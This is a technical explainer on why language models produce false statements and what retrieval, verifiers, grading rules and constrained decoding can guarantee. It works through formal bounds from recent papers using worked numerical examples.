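# What retrieval and verification can guarantee about text sampled from a language model

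## Sampling, evidence and checking: the terms of the comparison

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by sampling from them. The answers are fluent and often correct, but nothing in the sampling step checks them against the world, so they can also contain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

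Engineers try to get truer text from a language model by giving it documents to work from, forbidding some continuations by rule, or checking what it has written and discarding what fails. Each method offers some guarantee under certain assumptions. The guarantees are hard to compare as stated, because people who build different systems use words like "grounded", "verified" and "correct" to mean different things.

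### How a language model writes

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at a time from that distribution, and each draw depends on the prompt and the tokens already drawn (*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, 2026).

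The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, for a text made of the tokens x₀ to x_T:

p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_T | x₀, …, x_T₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

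Any probability distribution over texts can be factored this way, so the formula is not itself a defect. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and they trace errors to the way training fits a model to its data. Most current models work token by token, except for diffusion language models, which *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines.

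"Local admissibility distribution" is a descriptive name for the probabilities that a model gives to possible continuations of the text so far. These probabilities measure what plausibly comes next, not what is true. The name is not standard (researchers mostly say "next-token distribution"), and it can mislead readers who know conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error thresholds from labelled examples, where "admissible" means acceptable as an answer. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency Through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) uses the word for an output that is, for instance, close enough to a reference answer, a test that a locally admissible continuation can fail.

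### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Tanzania. The capital is Dodoma, but older atlases name Dar es Salaam, which is still the largest city. The first row of the table gives invented probabilities for four answers. A valid output is one that contains no error by the standard of the task, so "I don't know" counts as valid.

The other rows show the effect of lowering the temperature, T. The software divides every score by T before softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, squaring the four probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.365, so Dar es Salaam's probability becomes 0.25/0.365, or 0.68. By convention, T = 0 means always taking the most probable token.

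| Temperature | Dar es Salaam (wrong) | Dodoma (right) | Arusha (wrong) | "I don't know" | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 1, a user who asks ten times gets about three right answers, and the disagreement among the ten is at least a warning. At temperature 0, the user gets the same wrong city every time. If Dodoma had started with a probability of 0.50, setting the temperature to 0 would have removed the error. Lowering the temperature favors whichever answer is already most probable and cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, which is why *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) does not treat it as a remedy for hallucination.

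Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. They took 1,000 wrong answers that two small models had given with near-certainty at temperature 0 and asked each question ten more times at several temperatures. One model, Mistral-7B, repeated the same wrong answer 44% of the time at temperature 1, 83% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.2. The right answer appeared in 12% of draws at temperature 1 and in about 1% at 0.2. Because these errors were selected for the model's high confidence, they are unusually likely to recur. Over whole tasks the effect is smaller and its direction varies. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found it negligible. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a study from the vendor Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. Temperature 0 gave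 the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but most of the models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures.

The table simplifies by treating each answer as a single draw. Real answers run over many tokens, and temperature acts on each token separately. Karan and Du prove that this is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.4 and token B with probability 0.6. Only one answer can follow A, while three equally likely answers can follow B, each with an overall probability of 0.2. The answer starting with A is therefore the most probable. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises its probability to 0.16/0.28, or 0.57. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token instead, which lowers it to 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, and temperature 0 never produces it. *Sharpen Without Search*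 (2026) explains that the two methods differ because temperature compares next tokens with no information about where they lead. A low temperature therefore does not reliably return the model's most probable answer, let alone the true one.

### Plausible, supported, accepted, true

An output is plausible if the model gives it substantial probability in its context. "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" is plausible and false. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These answers were also plausible, and all three were false because his birthday is in autumn.

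An output is supported, or grounded, if it follows from the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are true. With a 1970 atlas as the document, "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" is supported but, today, false. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" is true, but a report on Tanzanian coffee exports does not support it. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also separates the two properties and argues that a system can certify support but not truth, because checking support requires only the answer and the evidence. The distinction matters for citations. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct while the sources it cites do not support it.

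A verifier, or checker, is anything that accepts or rejects outputs, such as a test suite, a second model acting as judge, a proof checker or a person. A checker that only looks answers up in a list of Tanzanian cities accepts the false statement "The capital of Tanzania is Arusha". *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The task is to write a program that decides whether a number is prime, and the only test tries the number 3. The program `return n == 3` passes this test, although it gives the wrong answer for every other prime.

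An output is true if the world is as the output describes it. "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" is true even if the model gives it a probability of 0.30, the documents don't mention it and the checker's list omits it. An output can also have the other three properties and be false. If the model's context contains the 1970 atlas and the checker compares answers with the same atlas, the false answer "Dar es Salaam" is plausible, supported and accepted.

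### Where a design can intervene

The simplest design checks finished outputs without changing how the model samples them. The system draws an answer, runs a checker and returns the answer if it passes. Otherwise it draws again or abstains, meaning it declines to answer. With the probabilities in the table's first row and a checker that accepts only the capital named in a current gazetteer, the system needs 1/0.30, or about 3.3, draws on average to reach Dodoma.

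Retrieval-augmented generation acts before the model generates its first token. Software fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's context, so the model computes p(answer | question, documents) instead of p(answer | question). A current encyclopedia page might raise the probability of "Dodoma" from 0.30 to 0.97. The answer is still sampled, so the model would still give a different answer in an average of three cases out of a hundred.

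A system can also intervene while the text is being written, either by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero or by checking the partial text. Forbidding tokens can make errors more likely, because it rescales the remaining probabilities. A rule that allows only city names, for example, removes "I don't know" and raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.65 to 0.68. Checking partial text can be far harder than checking finished text. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with Boolean circuits, which take a string of true-or-false inputs and return true or false. Checking a complete string takes one run of the circuit, but deciding whether a partial string can be completed so that the circuit returns true is NP-complete, and no known method does this efficiently in every case.

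Deployed systems combine these designs. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a tool for rewriting personal documents that pairs instructions to keep to the source with deterministic checks. In a test with GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0, the full set of defences cut detected errors from 62 to 3. This drop somewhat overstates the tool's effect, because 55 of the 62 errors belonged to a class whose count the defences bring to zero by construction. Errors outside that class fell from 7 to 3.

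### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Wilf and colleagues let Y be the set of correct outputs for a given problem and Z the set of outputs that the verifier accepts. They call the verifier sound if Z ⊆ Y, so that it never accepts a wrong output, and complete if Y ⊆ Z, so that it never rejects a correct one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Most real verifiers are neither, and two rates describe them. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, which is one if the verifier is complete. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, which is zero if the verifier is sound.

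The one-test suite for prime numbers is unsound. Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a specification (a formal statement of what the program must do), is sound but incomplete. It accepts only programs that meet the specification, but it rejects some that do. Wilf and colleagues derive the incompleteness from a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice, which implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs in a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Soundness is relative to the specification, so if the specification leaves out something the user wanted, Verus does not check for it.

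The definitions for verifiers that ask random questions allow a small probability of error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies models that answer a question and then defend the answer against a verifier's queries. The verifier has soundness error s if, for every question, it accepts each wrong answer with probability at most s, however powerful the program defending that answer. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the matching completeness error, the probability of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. A language model used as a verifier has no such bounds on its errors. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), it may reject valid arguments and accept flawed ones near the limit of its competence.

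### How strong a guarantee is

The strongest kind of guarantee covers every output. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model's 90% score on algebra benchmarks does not assure Bob that 42 is correct. If a sound verifier accepts 42, Bob has that assurance regardless of which model produced the answer.

A weaker guarantee covers only a stated share of outputs, so its meaning depends on which outputs are counted. The conformal method of Kladny and colleagues returns a set of answers that contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is taken over new cases from the same source as the labelled examples. With α at 0.1, up to one case in ten may fail, and the method does not identify which. *BEAVER* (2025) instead bounds the probability that one model's response to one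 prompt obeys a given rule. The program explores the tree of possible continuations. The total probability of the finished responses found so far that obey the rule is a lower bound, and one minus the total for those that break it is an upper bound. If the program stopped after classifying Dodoma and Dar es Salaam in the example above, it would put the chance of a valid answer between 0.30 and 0.50. The actual figure is 0.35, and further search can only narrow the interval.

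A guarantee that holds for every output can also give a lower bound on the share of outputs that are right. Suppose a verifier with soundness error s accepts a share β of a model's answers. The wrong answers it accepts make up at most s of the total, so at least β − s of the answers are right. With β = 0.90 and s = 0.01, at least 89% are right.

A measured error rate is not a guarantee, because the rate can rise when a model is given longer documents. In Roig's study, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of questions about things absent from its documents when those documents ran to 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate for any model was nearly three times as high, and at 200,000, every model tested was above 10%.

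All of these guarantees have the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds for every output, or for this share of outputs." If Verus and the software beneath it work correctly, every program it accepts meets its specification. For the conformal method, if the new case and the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution, the returned set contains an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. Roig's percentage is stated without assumptions, so anyone who wants to apply it to other documents has to assume that those documents resemble the ones in the test.

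A sound checker of support guarantees that every accepted answer follows from the atlas. If the atlas is also correct and current, this becomes a guarantee that every accepted answer is true. The 1970 edition is out of date, so the checker accepts Dar es Salaam even though it is working as designed.

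## Why a model trained on true text still samples false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that even if every training document were true, a model that fits the documents well would still produce false statements, and they derive a minimum rate. The web text that models learn from contains plenty of errors, but removing them would not be enough to prevent hallucination.

Their proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust a model until it gives high probability to a large body of text. Developers then turn the resulting base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. Post-training can lower the error rate.

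### From writing answers to classifying them

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. A proof that models err therefore has to use the fact that in pretraining, models are trained to match the distribution of the training text rather than to avoid false statements.

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid texts V and the errors E. Training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The base model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

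They compare writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. An examiner flips a fair coin. On heads, the examiner draws a text from p, which is always valid. On tails, the examiner picks an error from E, each with equal probability. A classifier then has to label the text as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as this classifier: it accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the examiner's texts that the model labels wrongly, then

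err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model and the training text.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the examiner presents it with probability 1/(2|E|). Each accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

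Suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts, and let r be their total probability under the training distribution p. They contribute r/2 to err_iiv, because only half the test examples come from p. The model also puts a total probability within δ of r on texts below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid texts, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

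To illustrate the terms with an invented example, suppose the texts are answers to a question about one person's birthday. In the training distribution, half of the answers give the right date and half are "I don't know". There are two valid answers and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.0055.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains half the time, otherwise picks a date at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.499 |
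| Always abstains | 0.25 | 0.5 | below 0 | 0 |
| Abstains half the time, otherwise gives the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row has learned how often people answer the question but not the answer, and the bound nearly equals its error rate. The model that always abstains has not learned the answer either. It avoids errors only by departing from the training distribution, and δ measures that departure.

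### Why training keeps δ small

Let A be the set of texts x that the model accepts, meaning those with p̂(x) above 1/|E|. Then δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between the probabilities of A under the model and under the training distribution. Anyone with access to the model can estimate δ by sampling texts from the model and from the training distribution, then comparing the fractions that fall above the threshold.

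Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often outcomes occur. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares only two totals. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying p̂(x) by a factor s for every text in A, then rescaling all the probabilities so they sum to one. They calculate that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s in one direction lowers the loss, so any family of models flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish pretraining with a small δ.

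OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training with reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. However, OpenAI measured the probabilities of the options A to D, not those of whole written answers. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which preceded the Is-It-Valid proof, interpret the same measurements as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration.

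### Facts that appear only once

The inequality is informative only when err_iiv is large, that is, when valid texts are hard to tell from errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to reject misspellings that were not in its training data. It cannot work out a missing birthday this way, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues define a setting of arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and "I don't know" is also a valid response. The training data consist of N question-and-answer pairs. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

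The singleton rate matters because it estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new, by a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the items in a large random sample occur only once, that chance is about 20%. A calibrated model has to answer new questions about as often as people do in the training distribution, and when the question is about a birthday it hasn't seen, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

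The theorem holds for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99% over the random facts and training data:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and N = 100 million, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146, so err ≥ 0.18 − δ. The bound could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this case is at most about 0.201. With one million training examples, the bound drops to about 0.077 − δ, and with ten thousand it is below zero.

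*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to explain why errors cluster on certain kinds of fact. Country capitals appear many times in any large training set, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem forces no errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong (the probabilities for Tanzania in the earlier table were invented). An obscure person's date of death may appear in only one obituary, so the singleton rate for such dates can be high.

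Language models are known for inventing references to books and articles. Authors and publishers list the same work on many pages, so the singleton rate for references should be low. The invented references are consistent with a lower bound based on that rate, but something else must cause them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to encode much besides titles. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text. Both explanations support letting a system look references up.

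A poor model can cause errors even where the data contain a clear pattern. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". Both endings follow the words "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only endings, it is wrong at least half the time.

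### What the proof covers

The proof assumes error-free training data and a user whose questions come from the same distribution as that data. Real training text contains errors and real users ask unusual questions, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual base models to do worse than the bound.

Kalai and Vempala point out that writing one word at a time does not cause the errors. Their proof uses only the probabilities of whole texts, so it would apply equally to a model that produced a page in one step. They add that training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. But they leave open the possibility that a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, could start a sentence that it lacks the computing power to finish truthfully.

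The other qualification is that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a table of known answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. By the inequality, its δ would have to be large, which is acceptable in a product that nobody uses to predict text. Kalai and colleagues note in their summary for OpenAI that such a system would still fall short of 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer.

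The inequality has a version for models that respond to prompts, so it still holds when the prompt includes retrieved documents, but those documents can make the lower bound too small to matter. If a document in the prompt gives the person's birthday, valid and invalid answers become easy to tell apart, so err_iiv falls and the lower bound falls with it. For statements about a supplied document, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucination, since a system that can check statements against the document can filter out those that fail.

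### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it doesn't know. But developers choose training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, an answer that has probability c of being right earns c points on average, so any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining. Using the model's probabilities from the earlier Tanzania example, the expected score for answering "Dar es Salaam" is 0.50 points. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

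"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability c of being correct then earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. If Dar es Salaam has a 0.5 chance of being correct, naming it at t = 0.75 earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, so the model does better to abstain.

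Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of grading on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They added a safeguard: each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The percentages of wrong answers below are approximate because they come from subtracting the reported scores.

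| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, but it lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the questions stated the rule. A program that always abstained would have beaten them.

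The experiment shows that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile depends on the grading rule. It does not test whether developers would train their models differently under the new rule. Users also rarely state how sure they want a model to be, which limits how well such a benchmark represents ordinary use. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

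### Learning what is valid from valid examples

The theorems so far are about how often a model errs. An older branch of learning theory, which doesn't use probabilities, is about whether a program that sees only valid examples can ever learn to produce only valid text.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly chooses a language K, which is an infinite set of strings, from an infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the strings of K one at a time, eventually revealing every one. After each step, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen. The algorithm can look up whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on whether its outputs are in K. It generates in the limit if, from some step on, all its outputs are in K.

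Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied the harder task of identifying K. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this in general, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of candidate languages.

Suppose the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", and the adversary has revealed only strings of even length. The algorithm cannot determine which one is K, but another string of even length is valid either way. In general, the algorithm looks for a candidate that contains every string revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. A candidate listed before K that lacks some string in K is ruled out once the adversary reveals such a string. From some step on, K therefore passes the test, and any later candidate that passes must be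 a subset of K. The algorithm can then safely generate from the last passing candidate it has examined.

The theorem does not give the step at which the errors stop, and the algorithm cannot detect it. To avoid errors, the algorithm may also limit its output to narrower and narrower parts of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether it could avoid this narrowing.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a broad class that includes next-token models can be both consistent and have breadth. The training examples are random draws from an unknown language K in the collection. A generator is consistent if, as the training set grows, the probability that it can output anything outside K, or anything copied from the training set, goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output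 every unseen string of K goes to one. The range of outputs of a generator with both properties would match K and so reveal which language K is, but Gold and Angluin had shown that this is usually impossible to learn from valid examples.

A generator is inconsistent if it gives even one invalid string a probability of one in a trillion, so the theorem is about whether errors can occur at all. Unlike the singleton bound, it doesn't quantify how often they occur.

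Neither result assumes a limit on the algorithm's memory. A larger store of true documents would not remove the conflict between consistency and breadth, because it would only add valid examples, and the learner already gets an unlimited supply of those. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the learner can achieve both properties for any countable collection if it also receives strings labelled as outside K. They take this as a sign that post-training feedback, which marks some outputs as bad, may be very important for reducing hallucinations without narrowing what a model can say.

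### When the facts do not fit in memory

A model might also see every fact in training but lack the room to store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate this problem with a closed world, in which the training data contain all the facts and every other plausible claim is false. The facts are a random subset of a much larger set of claims, so no pattern distinguishes them from the false claims. The model has a limited number of bits to remember the facts and must give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1.

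The paper's main theorem gives the minimum memory for n facts as about n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits. μ_K is the distribution of confidence scores on facts, μ_N is the distribution on false claims, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are. A model that separates facts from false claims more sharply needs more memory.

Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimizes logarithmic loss, the kind of loss used in pretraining, by giving all facts the same high confidence instead of forgetting some or becoming unsure of everything. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but gives a fraction q of them exactly the same high confidence as the facts. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

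Suppose a model must store 10,000 valid identity numbers out of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about 1 in 1,024 false numbers with high confidence, or about ten billion in total. With 20 bits, it still accepts about ten million. Any confidence threshold that accepts the valid numbers also accepts these false ones, even if the threshold was set using labelled examples, as long as the scores come from the model alone. For yes-or-no decisions in general, a false-positive rate of zero requires either unlimited memory or a model that rejects every claim.

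Guo and Li trained small transformers (8,767 to 33,085 parameters) to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The distributions of scores implied about 12% more stored information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identity numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Twelve such runs came within 14–22% of the minimum, so prior training on ordinary text did not noticeably ease the limit. These models scored claims rather than writing answers, so applying the result to chatbots assumes that chatbots rely on a similar judgment when they write.

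Real knowledge also includes rules, from which a model can infer facts it has never seen. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide the information that a model keeps from its training data into three parts: the rules, the atomic facts that no rule implies, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. All three draw on one budget. If the model recognizes every atomic fact, and atomic facts are rare among plausible claims, then the share of false atomic claims that it accepts is at least

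exp(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

where C is the total budget, C_rule and C_gen are the least amounts that go to the rules and to the record of examples, and n₁ is the number of atomic facts. The unit of information is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With 7 nats per fact and nothing spent elsewhere, the model accepts at least 0.09% of false claims. If learning the rules takes 2 of the 7 nats, the minimum is 0.67%.

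They tested this by training transformers on artificial facts, each linking two symbolic entities by a relation. Rules combine two such facts into a third, as "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. With the amount of training data fixed, models of a given size accepted more false atomic claims when the data followed more rules. Larger models were less affected. The agreement with the theory is qualitative, because the experiments did not measure the three parts separately and the theorem does not predict how training divides the budget among them.

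A system with outside memory avoids these two limits. Guo and Li give this as a reason for retrieval, as do Xu and colleagues. If the system can consult a list of the valid identity numbers, the model no longer has to store them. The singleton bound is harder to avoid because it concerns facts missing from the training data, and a database helps only if it contains the missing fact.

### Asking during training whether an output is invalid

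Kalavasis and colleagues' positive result assumes that the learner is given invalid examples. A learner could also find them by producing texts and asking whether each one is invalid. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) calls whatever answers this question an invalidity oracle. The oracle could be a person for ordinary sentences, or the compiler for mathematical formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, since it rejects a formula with unmatched brackets.

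The learner starts with a family Q of candidate distributions and some valid examples. It tries to fit the examples almost as well as the best distribution in Q that never produces invalid output, while almost never producing invalid output itself. The number of questions it needs depends on whether learning is proper, meaning its final distribution must belong to Q, or improper, meaning it need not.

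The number of questions proper learning requires can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Hanneke and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simple case in which every distribution in Q outputs 0 half the time and some other number i the rest. All the examples are 0, and only one value of i is valid. A proper learner has to choose a distribution from Q, so it must find that value, which takes about half a million questions on average if there are a million possibilities. An improper learner can choose a distribution outside Q that always outputs 0, which is always valid and fits the examples perfectly.

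Their improper algorithm works in rounds:

1. It picks the distribution in Q that best fits the valid examples and gives no probability to any output already known to be invalid.
2. It draws samples from this distribution and asks the oracle about each one.
3. If none is invalid, it returns the distribution. Otherwise it adds the invalid samples to its list and starts another round.

If no distribution passes within a set number of rounds, the algorithm picks one of the rejected distributions at random and filters its outputs. The filter keeps an output only if a distribution from some later round could also have produced it, and otherwise replaces it with an output known to be valid. Later distributions had to avoid all the invalid samples found before them, so they share few invalid outputs with the earlier one.

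If the oracle's answers are correct, the resulting generator meets chosen limits on both invalid output and loss of fit with probability at least 3/4, and repeating the procedure raises this probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of questions is polynomial in the required precision and grows only logarithmically with the size of Q. The running time is also polynomial if step 1 is efficient, but finding the best fit under such constraints may not be efficient for a large neural network. A suitable oracle can also be hard to obtain. A compiler can answer a million questions about brackets, but answering as many about obscure birthdays requires a source that records them.

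## Restricting which token may come next

A system can also leave the trained model unchanged and exclude some tokens at each step by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. The guarantee depends on how the system chooses which tokens to exclude.

### Removing improbable tokens

The most common rules use only the tokens' probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed threshold.

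*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why these rules make text more coherent. The training loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then appears, so models learn to give every word a little probability. The paper describes the result as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the uniform part.

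Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove when a threshold removes every token that never occurs in a given context. Suppose the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The tokens that can occur have a total true probability of 1, so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any token that never occurs. A threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) or more therefore removes every such token, and everything the system samples has a nonzero probability in real language.

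The assumption is demanding. At the thresholds Hewitt and colleagues suggest, around 0.0009, the guarantee holds only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If the model gives some token 10% less than its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.1, which would also remove many good words. Top-p can also remove good words. GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other surname.

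Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the text is possible language, not that it is true. Finlayson and colleagues use internet text as a stand-in for the "true" distribution, and people do write that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania, so a perfect threshold would keep that sentence. With the probabilities from the earlier Tanzania table, top-p at 0.9 removes only "I don't know", which makes a wrong answer more likely, just as the rule that allowed only city names did. A threshold of 0.4 leaves only Dar es Salaam.

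### Masking tokens that break a grammar

Databases and compilers reject text that departs from their format, so many systems restrict a model to strings that a grammar permits. A grammar is a set of rules that defines the permitted strings, such as all valid files in the data format JSON. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, set out the procedure:

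1. The software samples a token from the model's distribution.
2. A checker decides whether the text so far, plus this token, can still be extended into a permitted string.
3. If it can, the software appends the token. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.
4. The software accepts the end-of-text marker only when the text is already a permitted string.

The proof that this works is by induction. The text starts completable, each step keeps it completable, and step 4 ensures that the final text is permitted. The procedure never runs out of tokens to try, because the vocabulary includes all common single characters. An ordinary compiler cannot do step 2's check, because it rejects unfinished programs.

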